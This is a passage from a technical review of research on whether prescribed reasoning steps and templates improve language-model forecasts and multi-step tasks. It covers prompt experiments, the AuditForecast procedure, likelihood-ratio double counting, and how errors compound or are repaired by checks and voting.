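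Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning reduces implicit bias, such as linking men with careers and women with family. The idea came directly from the grammar result. Some psychologists think implicit bias comes from the same kind of unspoken statistical learning, so if reasoning disrupts that learning, it should also reduce the bias. Apsel and Jones had models pair listed words with names such as Ben and Julia, and scored the pairings from −1 to 1, where 1 is fully stereotyped and 0 is unbiased.

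Thinking lowered the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. o3 also scored much lower than GPT-4.1 (0.13 against 0.41), though these are different models. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Apsel and Jones then tried words with no social meaning, such as "cause", which is neutral but usually appears next to bad things like damage or illness. Reasoning did not reduce those associations, so it doesn't seem to disrupt statistical associations in general. The models may instead have detected the social stereotypes and avoided them, as their training encourages.

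### When a template could do this kind of harm

Nearly all of these studies compare reasoning with no reasoning, so they can't show that prescribed steps are worse than free reasoning. Their findings apply to a template only if it makes a model reason in words about something it would judge better without them. This is less likely with a reasoning model, which writes at length with or without a template.

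The Halden forecast relies mostly on documents and figures, so reasoning in words is unlikely to make it worse. But if the analyst added photographs of Halden's shops and a field for describing the shelves, a weaker model might base the later fields on its description even if the photographs plainly contradicted it. Asking the model directly whether the shelves look empty could be safer.

Prescribing a step can also undo the harm. When Liu and colleagues told the models to match licence plates in the vehicle task, free reasoning did as well as direct answers. This worked because the researchers knew a procedure that solves the task and could state it in a sentence. For the grammars, they tried prompts that steered the model towards more suitable reasoning, as well as tree of thought, a method in which the model explores several lines of reasoning. Tree of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy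 only from 62.5% to 64.6%, still about 30 points below its direct answers.

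## Do prescribed steps improve the forecasts of language models?

Forecasting is a good test of prescribed reasoning steps because every forecast eventually gets a score. Early tests changed only the wording of a prompt, and most wordings made little difference. In 2026 researchers reported better results from systems that also search the web, run code and combine the parts with a formula. These additions make it harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the steps.

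### Thirty-eight prompts and no search

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Two of the researchers, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, had helped run the Good Judgment Project. Without web search, the models answered 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, after their training data ended, such as whether the social media company X would declare bankruptcy that year. The control prompt asked only for a probability in a fixed format.

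Each of the other 37 prompts added one idea. The base-rate prompt told the model to start from how often similar events had happened and adjust from there. The Fermi prompt told it to estimate the main components and combine them. The Bayesian prompt told it to start with a prior probability, update it for each new piece of information, and finish with the last updated figure. In "propose-evaluate-select", the model wrote five candidate answers, assessed them and picked the best.

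The table shows some of the changes in Brier score relative to the control. Negative numbers are improvements. The last column gives the forecasts' average distance from 50%, in percentage points.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 |
| "Out of 100 similar cases" | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Step by step (free reasoning) | −0.011 | 17.2 |
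| Pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | 16.7 |
| Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | +0.033 | 17.5 |

In the main analysis, only the two largest losses are statistically significant, and they are also large in practical terms. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and the four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227 across all the prompts, so a loss of 0.03 removes most of their advantage over that forecaster.

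A simpler analysis gave more encouraging results, with significant gains for the base-rate prompt and the "100 similar cases" prompt. But it treated every forecast as independent, although the same four models answered the same 100 questions, so the main analysis deserves more weight.

The step-by-step prompt, which lets the model reason freely, improved forecasts exactly as much as the base-rate prompt, so the base rate itself may have added nothing. The Bayesian prompt scored about 0.04 worse than free reasoning.

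The Bayesian prompt also produced the most extreme forecasts of the 38 prompts, and extreme forecasts score very badly when they are wrong. But extremeness can't fully explain the results, because the step-by-step and Fermi prompts moved forecasts equally far from 50%, and only the step-by-step prompt did better than the control.

### Longer prompts and an automated search

Real templates usually contain several steps, so Schoenegger and colleagues then tested 18 other prompts, most of them longer, and added the early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. One prompt combined the promising ideas from research on human judgment: a base rate, pros and cons, stories in which the event does and doesn't happen, and a count out of 100 similar cases. It improved the Brier score by 0.009, which was not significant. Combining the base-rate prompt with step-by-step reasoning made no difference.

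The only significant effect was a loss of 0.023, from a prompt that expert human forecasters wrote. Under this prompt, the model first gives odds for the event. It then generates two or three related statements, gives new odds assuming each is true, and ends with its overall odds.

For Halden, one such statement might be "Halden fails to refinance its March loan". But the prompt has no step for estimating how likely the statement is, or what the odds would be if it were false. So the model can't weight the scenarios as in the earlier bankruptcy calculation, and has to choose a final probability with some dramatic conditional probabilities already in its context. This may be why forecasts under this prompt averaged 50%, while the reported averages for individual models across all prompts ranged from 41.5% to 44.8%.

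People may not have found the right wording, so Wilson had a program search for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 25 prompts, and the program scored them on 112 Metaculus questions. Gemini then altered and combined the best five to make the next batch, and the process repeated until the program had tried 100 prompts. Wilson tested the top few on 230 new questions against Metaculus's own template, so this test compares templates with one another.

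Wilson didn't wait for outcomes. He scored each forecast $p$ against the Metaculus crowd's forecast $c$, as if the crowd were exactly right:

$$100\,\big[\,c\,(\log_2 p + 1) + (1-c)\,(\log_2(1-p) + 1)\,\big]$$

Always saying 50% scores 0, and copying the crowd on every question would have scored 38.8.

| Model | Metaculus template | Two best prompts from the search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 0.4 and 11.7 |
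| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 and 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 and 18.1 |

Only the weakest model clearly improved, and it had started out worse than always answering 50%. The prompts that worked best for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on arguing both sides. They also helped two other OpenAI models, but Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse with them. Some of these differences could be due to chance.

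Harmful prompts were easier to find than helpful ones. Many did badly both in the search and on the new questions, and Wilson noticed that prompts with "Bayesian" in their names seemed to do worse than the Metaculus template. His scoring method would wrongly penalise any prompt that made a model better than the crowd.

### Subquestions with their own research

A template can also make a model do more research. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tried this on 500 questions about late 2025. For each question, an agent wrote three to five subquestions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then read this work along with the ordinary research and gave the final probability. This template is loose, because the researchers required subquestions but let the agent choose them.

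The Brier score improved from 0.141 with ordinary research to 0.132 with subquestions. Bosse and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the evidence falls just short of the usual standard. The forecasts with subquestions did better in 94.4% of their 10,000 resamples of the questions.

All of the gain came from calibration. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while discrimination got slightly worse, from 0.091 to 0.083.

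The subquestions also brought in much more research, most of it done two days after the original research. The answer to a question close to its deadline could become known in those two days, though the delay hardly matters for a question that stays open until December. The experiment had no comparison group of forecasts with the same amount of extra research but no subquestions. Bosse and colleagues mainly wanted to check that more effort leads to better forecasts on their questions, and the experiment is better evidence for that than for the value of splitting questions up.

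### How AuditForecast builds a forecast

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, tested a procedure much closer to what human forecasters recommend. They criticize ordinary forecasting agents for using narrative aggregation, in which an agent collects evidence, discusses it in prose and then states a probability without calculating it. Their system, AuditForecast, is a three-stage template with a JSON form for the model to fill in. The model can search the web and run code.

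Their example is whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. In the first stage, the model decides whether a quantitative method suits the question, looks up its inputs and computes a base probability. Here it found a share price of $296.71, estimated that the price typically moves by 1.53% a day and assumed no upward or downward drift. To close above $300, the shares had to rise by about 0.72 of a typical daily move, which gave a base probability of 23.6%. If no quantitative method fits a question, the prompt lets the model estimate the base probability from its general assessment of the situation.

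In the second stage, the model looks for developments that the base probability leaves out. Each candidate has to pass two checks. In the scope check, the model considers whether the base probability already includes the information. In the independence check, it considers whether two factors have the same underlying cause, and if they do, it should merge them or drop one.

In the third stage, the model gives each remaining factor a likelihood ratio, above 1 if it favours Yes and below 1 if it favours No. For Apple, it gave 0.85 for weak stock index futures overnight and 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly passed $300 during the day but closed above it only once. It gave 1.12 for good earnings and a share buyback. The formula then gave a 19% probability of Yes, and Apple closed below $300. Three research agents that wrote long reports on the same question had estimated 75%, 45% and 43%.

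One example is weak evidence, and this one also shows how much the checks depend on the model's judgment. Apple had announced those earnings almost three weeks earlier, so the share price presumably reflected them already, and a stricter scope check would have excluded the factor.

### The odds formula and double counting

The last stage works with odds, which are the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. With a base probability $p_0$ and likelihood ratios $LR_1$ to $LR_n$:

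$$o_0 = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}, \qquad o = o_0 \times LR_1 \times \cdots \times LR_n, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

Suppose an analyst wants the probability that Halden will fail to refinance its loan, and companies in its position fail 30% of the time. The base odds of failure are $0.30/0.70 = 0.43$. A supplier has started to demand payment in advance, which she thinks is 1.5 times as likely if the refinancing will fail as if it will succeed. A bank has spoken well of the company, which she thinks is 0.8 times as likely if the refinancing will fail. The odds become $0.43 \times 1.5 \times 0.8 = 0.51$, or a probability of 34%.

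The formula is only valid if each factor adds information that the others don't contain. (Strictly, the pieces of evidence must be independent once the outcome is known.) Suppose instead that the only news is a cut in Halden's credit rating, with a ratio of 2. The odds rise to 0.86 and the probability to 46%. If the template also lists the higher interest rate that lenders demand because of the cut, and gives it a ratio of 2 as well, the analyst counts the same news twice, which raises the odds to 1.71 and the probability to 63%.

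The scope check guards against a similar mistake. If the 30% already describes companies whose ratings have just been cut, the rating cut should get a ratio of 1, which leaves the answer at 30%.

Cao and colleagues found that the independence check led the model to merge factors in 43% of events. Without the check, the model kept an average of 2.62 factors in those events instead of 1.12 and moved further from the base probability, and the Brier score worsened from 0.088 to 0.104. Two stronger models reviewed the forecasts and found double counting at rates of 5.8% and 8.7% with the check, compared with 12.7% without it.

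Extreme likelihood ratios are another danger. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports an experiment in which models estimated how likely a piece of evidence would be if a person were a pilot, and how likely it would be if the person were a flight attendant. Claude and GPT-4o nearly always gave zero for the flight attendant, while people did so about a quarter of the time. A zero there makes the likelihood ratio infinite, and one infinite ratio in the formula produces a probability of 100% regardless of the other factors, so a template of this kind needs a limit on the ratios.

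### Results and ablations

Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with Think&Search, a standard agent that alternates between searching and reasoning freely. The questions came from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi and from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark, and all were still open when the models answered. The GPT models answered 831 questions and Gemini answered 709. Each cell gives the Brier score of Think&Search, then of AuditForecast.

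| Model | Polymarket | Kalshi | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1342 → 0.1225 | 0.1028 → 0.0870 | 0.1274 → 0.0922 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.1387 → 0.1270 | 0.1280 → 0.1074 | 0.1223 → 0.1211 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.1603 → 0.1420 | 0.1699 → 0.1284 | 0.1671 → 0.1324 |

AuditForecast did better in all nine comparisons, though GPT-5.4-mini gained almost nothing on FutureX. It also beat the market price on Polymarket with every model, but on Kalshi it did so only with GPT-5.4.

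The FutureX results for the GPT models come from 49 questions. GPT-5.4's large gain there looks unreliable, because the scores for the two difficulty levels imply that more than half of it came from about five questions.

In a test on 90 questions at different levels of reasoning effort, AuditForecast made better forecasts than the ordinary agent at medium and high effort while searching less, so extra searching doesn't explain the improvement. Its lead was largest at low effort, where the ordinary agent got much worse. A template may therefore partly replace thinking that the model would otherwise have to do itself.

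The gains varied by subject. On Polymarket, GPT-5.4's score improved from 0.160 to 0.126 on cryptocurrency questions but only from 0.254 to 0.252 on sport. The model can use a cryptocurrency's current price and usual movements to calculate the chance that it will cross a threshold. That doesn't fully explain the variation, because Kalshi's entertainment questions also showed a large gain.

The base probability seems to account for most of the accuracy on questions about thresholds. On 369 of these, it scored 0.0980 by itself, and adding the factors improved that to 0.0938. Two models built to forecast time series scored worse, at about 0.124, even though Cao and colleagues gave them a year of data for each question.

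To see which parts matter, Cao and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time, using GPT-5.4 on 37 Polymarket events:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full AuditForecast | 0.0764 |
| Base probability only | 0.0802 |
| Factors add or subtract percentage points | 0.0807 |
| Model combines the factors in prose | 0.0815 |
| No scope check | 0.0817 |
| No independence check | 0.0824 |

The full version did best, and every weakened version did slightly worse than ignoring the factors. But 37 events are far too few to establish this ranking. If one forecast for an event that didn't happen had been 25% instead of 50%, the average would have changed by 0.0051, which is equal to the difference between combining the factors by formula and combining them in prose.

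In a more informative comparison, on 149 questions, Cao and colleagues asked the same models to list evidence, give each item a weight and combine the weights by any method they liked. This looser template also produced a filled-in form with visible arithmetic, but its scores were worse than AuditForecast's by 0.009 to 0.019. The models almost always started at 50% and added or subtracted points for each item. Because that starting point was arbitrary, the resulting forecasts were too, which suggests that making a model show structured working isn't enough.

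### Checking the factors afterwards

A completed AuditForecast form lists each factor with its ratio, so reviewers can check them later. The form doesn't show whether a model can identify the factors its forecast depends on, which is a question about faithfulness.

Cao and colleagues had a language model with web search review GPT-5.4's share price forecasts after the outcomes were known. The reviewing model rated 73% of the factors as pointing in the right direction and 66% as having ratios of about the right size. Ratios were much more often too strong than too weak.

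The reviewing model knew how each question had turned out, which makes these figures hard to interpret. Good evidence often points to the wrong outcome. For example, if the base odds are even, a factor that deserves a ratio of 1.5 is followed by a Yes only 60% of the time. A reviewer who knows that a share price rose may also find it easy to see why good news mattered.

The review was probably more useful for finding omissions. GPT-5.4 included 74% of the important factors that it could have known about. News of a ceasefire with Iran was a main reason that shares rose across the market in the forecasts that resolved on 22 April 2026. The model often mentioned this news in its search summary but included it as a factor in only about half of those forecasts. It also missed patterns that no single search would reveal, such as the shares of several companies in one industry moving together.

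The template standardized the models' methods more than their inputs. For these questions, 92% of forecasts used the same type of price calculation, but they measured volatility from past prices, options, or both. The base-rate field in the Halden template leaves a similar choice to the model.

### Why Bayesian steps hurt in 2025 and helped in 2026

The two approaches have similar names but differ in nearly everything else.

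| | Bayesian prompt (2025) | AuditForecast (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Evidence | The question and the model's memory | Web search |
| Starting probability | Recalled or guessed | Computed from current data where possible |
| Overlapping evidence | No check | Scope and independence checks |
| Arithmetic | Written out in prose | Formula, with code |
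| Compared with | A direct answer | A search agent that reasons freely |

The 2025 prompt probably did harm in large part because the models could not search. It instructed them to update on "each new piece of information", but they received none. They could use only information they already had, much of which would also have influenced their starting probability. Updating on it again risks counting the same evidence twice, which is consistent with the unusually extreme forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the underlying reasoning.

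*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that sources improve models' forecasts but also make models less likely to give probabilities near 100%. But search can't explain why AuditForecast beat Think&Search, because both systems had access to it.

That difference can't be due to newer models either, since each comparison used the same model on both sides. Newer models may, however, be the reason Bayesian steps no longer do harm. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that language models were still far from updating their forecasts as people do, and that models trained to reason did better than their base versions.

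Newer models seem to have improved more at using evidence than at guessing without it. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions with no search, and newer or larger versions of Claude did not do significantly better. When Bosse and colleagues gave GPT-5 and the newer Gemini 3 Pro the same research, Gemini scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149 (lower is better).

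Doing the arithmetic in code prevents slips, but GPT-5.4 needs little help multiplying three numbers. Code matters more in the first stage, where the model has to turn a price and a volatility into a probability. This stage seems to be the most important structural difference, because it makes the model find particular data and do a calculation that an agent reasoning freely often leaves out. A better test would give Think&Search the same computed probability and let it reason freely from there, but Cao and colleagues don't report such a test.

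All of their main questions also resolved within a week. The Halden question stays open until June 2027, and no simple price model covers it. The analyst could start with default rates for companies with similar credit ratings, but these short-term forecasting results are weak evidence of how well the remaining steps would work over so long a period.

### Tests with the same evidence or similar effort

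A forecasting pipeline should at least beat a single call to the same model. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting* describes a small experiment in which a forecasting-bot developer tested GPT-5-mini in two setups: a pipeline that searched, summarised the research and averaged five forecasts, and a single call with search turned on. On about 30 Metaculus questions, the single call came significantly closer to the crowd's forecasts. *SocietyBench* (2026) reports that three general-purpose agent frameworks all lowered a model's forecasting score, mostly by worsening its calibration. These systems divide up the work but don't prescribe good forecasting steps, so the results are stronger evidence against extra calls than against templates.

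A pipeline should also beat a plain average of several forecasts, which can be surprisingly good. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, sorted 70 forecasting models into 16 groups. In 11 of the groups, a weighted average of two weaker models matched or beat the strongest one without a reasoning template.

Two studies from 2026 kept the evidence the same and changed only how the model turned it into a forecast. They reached opposite conclusions about formulas.

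In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a single model call that reads all the evidence with a pipeline in which each call sees only one item and judges how strongly it supports each possible answer. A program then keeps one item from each group with a common source and uses a formula to combine the judgments on those items with a prior. The pipeline did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration, and its advantage remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for access to the prior and the amount of computation. This is the closest study so far to the equal-effort test that the three views require, although some of the benchmark's tasks involve finding information rather than forecasting.

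Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that a model forecast better when it revised its own probability than when a formula calculated the update. For the formula, the model rated how typical each set of search results would be if the answer were Yes and if it were No, and the ratings were converted into likelihood ratios. On 80 questions, the best version of this method had a Brier score of about 0.117, compared with about 0.088 when the model simply revised its probability after reading the same results. The formula did worse even though Murphy had chosen the strength of its updates to suit these 80 questions. Asking the model directly for the likelihood ratio was worse still, and often gave a ratio in the wrong direction.

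Differences in the starting probability may explain some of the disagreement. Murphy's formula started from the market price if there was one and otherwise from 50%, like the looser template that performed worse than AuditForecast. LEAP computes its prior from past data when a reliable record exists, and it also removes evidence from a common source. But the studies also used different questions, models and ways of asking for the ratios.

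Murphy also tested a template without a formula, on 400 questions. After each search, the model filled in a form with its current probability, its confidence, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. On the Brier Index, which runs from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.0 points higher with the form than without it, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.0 points higher. The agent without the form had the same tools and the same limit of ten steps. On market questions, the form also reduced the typical spread between repeated runs from about 10 percentage points to 3 for both models.

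With Murphy's form, GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4 points, which could be chance, and its runs became slightly less consistent. Yet AuditForecast improved the same model on all three sets of questions. One difference is that Murphy's form included a running summary, while AuditForecast required a calculation from fresh data. An ordinary base rate doesn't seem to replace that calculation, since Murphy found that supplying one made almost no difference to an agent that could search for something better.

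## Do errors cancel or multiply from one step to the next?

AuditForecast passes the result of each stage to the next, so a wrong share price in the first stage would distort everything the model computes from it. People who distrust long procedures often support the worry with a simple formula. If a task has $n$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and one error ruins the result, then

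$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

At 95% accuracy per step, ten steps succeed with probability $0.95^{10} = 0.60$, and twenty with probability 0.36.

### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong, but many errors barely change it. In the Halden bankruptcy calculation, for example, doubling the risk after a successful refinancing had little effect on the answer. If three of the ten steps have no real effect on the result, the probability of success is $0.95^7 = 0.70$. The formula also leaves out later correction. A model that writes down a wrong subtotal may go back and correct it after producing an impossible total.

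Steps often go wrong for the same reason, so their errors are not independent. Suppose a model misreads one question in twenty, gets all ten steps wrong when it does, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Each step is still right 95% of the time, but now so is the whole chain. For steps that are simply right or wrong, then, a shared cause can make a chain more reliable than the formula predicts. (With numerical estimates, errors in the same direction compound.)

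People also use the formula to argue against splitting a task at all. That argument assumes that the steps are no easier than the whole task. If a model is right half the time when it answers in one go, splitting the task into ten steps with 95% accuracy each raises overall accuracy to about 60%. Splitting makes the result worse only when accuracy per step falls below $0.5^{1/10}$, or about 93.3%.

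The formula treats each field of a template as either right or wrong. That works for the date on which Halden's loan falls due, but not for an estimate such as a 30% chance of failing to refinance it, which can only be better or worse.

### What checks and votes can repair

Suppose someone adds a check after each step that finds and fixes 80% of the errors. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and a ten-step chain now succeeds with probability $0.99^{10} = 0.90$. This assumes the check never changes a right answer to a wrong one. If it spoils 1% of right answers, accuracy per step is 98.05%, and the chain succeeds 82% of the time.

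Voting is another repair. If a model gets a step right 90% of the time, three independent runs produce a correct majority with probability

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

Over ten steps, this raises the probability of success from 0.35 to 0.75.

The gain shrinks when the runs share errors. Suppose each run gets 10% of steps wrong, and half of those errors are on steps that every run gets wrong, perhaps because a filing uses a misleading term. On the remaining 95% of steps, each run errs independently about 5.3% of the time.

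| Repair | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 0.60 |
| Check that fixes 80% of errors | 0.990 | 0.90 |
| Same check, but it spoils 1% of right answers | 0.981 | 0.82 |
| None, less accurate model | 0.900 | 0.35 |
| Majority of three independent runs | 0.972 | 0.75 |
| Majority of three runs that share half their errors | 0.942 | 0.55 |

Even a thousand runs could not raise the last row above 0.95 for one step, or 0.60 for ten.

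### Wrong splits, wrong parts and wrong combinations

A procedure with several steps can fail in three ways, and checking each step catches only one of them. The Halden template might split the question badly, by asking about the loan due in March but not a larger one due in May. The model might get a part wrong, by reading a debt of £40 million as £4 million. Or it might get the parts right but combine them wrongly, as the analyst did in the earlier example by multiplying 30% by the wrong probability. Voting doesn't fix a bad split, because every run uses the same template.

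In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues counted similar failures in tasks with hidden rules. Models had to work out the rules from short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games that mixed normal rules with invented ones. In one poker game, five cards with consecutive prime values beat three of a kind.

Reasoning models did consistently worse than ordinary ones on the invented rules. On one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got between 55% and 65% right, while their reasoning counterparts got less than 25%. This resembles the artificial grammar result, but the pairs were not well matched. The version of DeepSeek-R1 that Jin and colleagues used has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

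Two people then classified each failed piece of reasoning from three reasoning models. In 79% to 95% of the failures, depending on the game and the model, the model answered a part of the problem wrongly. In 3% to 14%, it split the problem into the wrong parts, which was most common in poker. The most frequent mistake was doing arithmetic on things that aren't numbers, such as card suits.

The remaining failures, 1% to 8%, came from stopping too early or too late. Jin and colleagues call these summary errors, but they differ slightly from combining good parts badly. A task with one rule to find may seldom require combining parts. The last step can matter more in other tasks, as with the intelligence analysts who judged evidence better without reaching better conclusions.

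Jin and colleagues also describe mathematically how an early error develops. Let $e_k$ be the error in the model's belief after step $k$:

$$e_k = (1 - \gamma_k \alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma_k \varepsilon_k$$

Here $\alpha_k$, between −1 and 1, is how well the step's question targets what is still wrong, $\gamma_k$ is how far the model moves its belief in response, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise in the answer. Whether the old error shrinks or grows depends on the questions. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and well-aimed questions ($\alpha = 0.8$), each step leaves 60% of the old error, so 22% remains after three steps. With misleading questions ($\alpha = -0.4$), the old error grows by 20% a step and reaches 173% after three. Every step also adds noise in both cases. Nobody measured these quantities in a real model, but the equation is a useful alternative to $p^n$, in which old errors never shrink.

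Prescribed steps helped here. Jin and colleagues gave the reasoning models a template with three phases: identify the relevant cards or pieces, propose rules, and test the rules on further cases. They also tried worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Each change improved accuracy, and all three together usually did best, raising it by 20% to 40% on several invented rules in chess and dice. Unlike a list of factors to weigh, the template includes a step for testing the proposed rules. Jin and colleagues also knew what kind of rule the models had to find when they wrote it.

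### Long chains of easy steps

The formula can also give a more hopeful picture. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it around to ask how many steps a model can complete before its chance of a flawless run falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement that would look trivial on an ordinary test lets the model complete a chain ten times as long.

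To see whether real models behave this way, Sinha and colleagues gave them a task that required no planning. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they answered without reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

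Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They did worse when they had to do both and keep a running total. Their accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, so a constant $p$ doesn't describe their performance.

The decline came partly from the growing length of the text and partly from the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total. Very large models without reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still did worse after one that contained errors.

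Qwen3 models with thinking turned on didn't show this effect, and did just as well on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in one reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the formula held, GPT-5 would be making about one error in 10,000 steps.

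Results are less favourable on a puzzle in which models also have to find the steps. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and o3, to rearrange a list by swapping neighbours. Accuracy fell below 50% once a puzzle needed between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, they fitted an error rate that starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every step. A constant 2% rate would leave 55% of 30-step chains free of errors, while the rising rate leaves 34%, which is what they measured. This match is expected because they chose the rates to fit those data, but a statistical test also favoured a rising rate over a constant one.

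Guo and colleagues argue that the rise occurs because attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, spreads more thinly as a chain grows. In their measurements, this accounts for only about a tenth of the rise. Longer puzzles are also harder to plan, which may explain some of the gap between 31 swaps and 2,176 additions. Guo and colleagues limit their claim to tasks in which a model must track something exactly, and exclude approximate judgments. A five-field template is far shorter than any of these chains, so a mistake in one early field is a greater danger to the Halden forecast than gradual decay.

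### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how well voting can work in good conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes $2^{20} - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575.

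They made a separate call for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer had three more votes than any other. If there are only two candidate answers, and the right one has probability $p$ in each call, a required lead of $k$ votes picks it with probability

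$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

Suppose a model makes one mistake in every 1,000 moves. Without voting, it has essentially no chance of finishing the puzzle. If the winning move must lead by two votes, the chance is 35%, and if it must lead by three, the chance is 99.9%. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, and it made every move correctly.

Shared errors were still a threat. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong much more often than that, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, and that badly formatted ones often came from confused reasoning too. They discarded both kinds instead of repairing them, which reduced the number of shared errors.

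Sinha and colleagues had much less success with voting, which improved Gemma 3 12B only slightly when applied to each running total. One likely reason is that all the votes were based on the same history, including past mistakes, while each call in the Hanoi system was given only the current position.

Few tasks suit this method as well as the Towers of Hanoi, because people supplied a working strategy, every step had one right answer, and two answers agreed only if they were identical. Meyerson and colleagues describe this as execution and leave insight, such as finding the strategy, mostly for future work. A Halden pipeline could vote on the date of the loan. It could also vote on the chance of bankruptcy after a failed refinancing, but agreement there would show only that the model tends to give that number.

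### When several agents share the work

Warnings about multi-step systems sometimes cite a much larger figure from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that agents working independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a central agent coordinated them and checked their work.

These figures estimate, from the number of tokens used, how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused. They are not ratios of failure rates. A single agent failed on about 53% of tasks, so no system could fail 17 times as often. The independent agents failed on 63%, or 1.2 times as often. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the systems, the amplification figure no longer had a statistically significant relationship with performance.

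The independent agents were also at an unusual disadvantage because the system joined their outputs together without a vote or any comparison. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a bound for a similar case. If $n$ workers err independently and any surviving error spoils the result, the whole fails at most $n$ times as often as one worker. Ten workers, each with a 5% error rate, fail 8 times as often as one, which is close to that limit. A checker that catches 80% of the errors reduces this to 1.9 times.

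Kim and colleagues' results on whole tasks are more useful. They compared five designs on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and computing budget for each, using models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On financial analysis, where one agent could read news about regulation while another went through company filings, a coordinated team raised the average score from 0.35 to 0.63. On a planning task in Minecraft, every team did worse than a single agent, and the average score fell from 0.57 to as low as 0.17. A single agent built a wall in three short turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, and used much of its computing budget on messages.

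Across all tasks and designs, using several agents lowered performance by 0.3% on average. Gathering evidence about Halden resembles the financial task, so separate calls could help there. Estimating the risk of bankruptcy after a failed refinancing depends on what the earlier steps found, so a separate agent would help less.

### How many steps are too many

If smaller steps are easier but each one is another chance to fail, some intermediate number of steps should work best. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, model this trade-off. In a simple version, with $T$ for the difficulty of the task, $M$ for the capability of the model and $\sigma$ for the chance of setting up a step wrongly, a chain of $N$ steps succeeds with probability

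$$A(N) = \left[(1-\sigma)\left(1 - \frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

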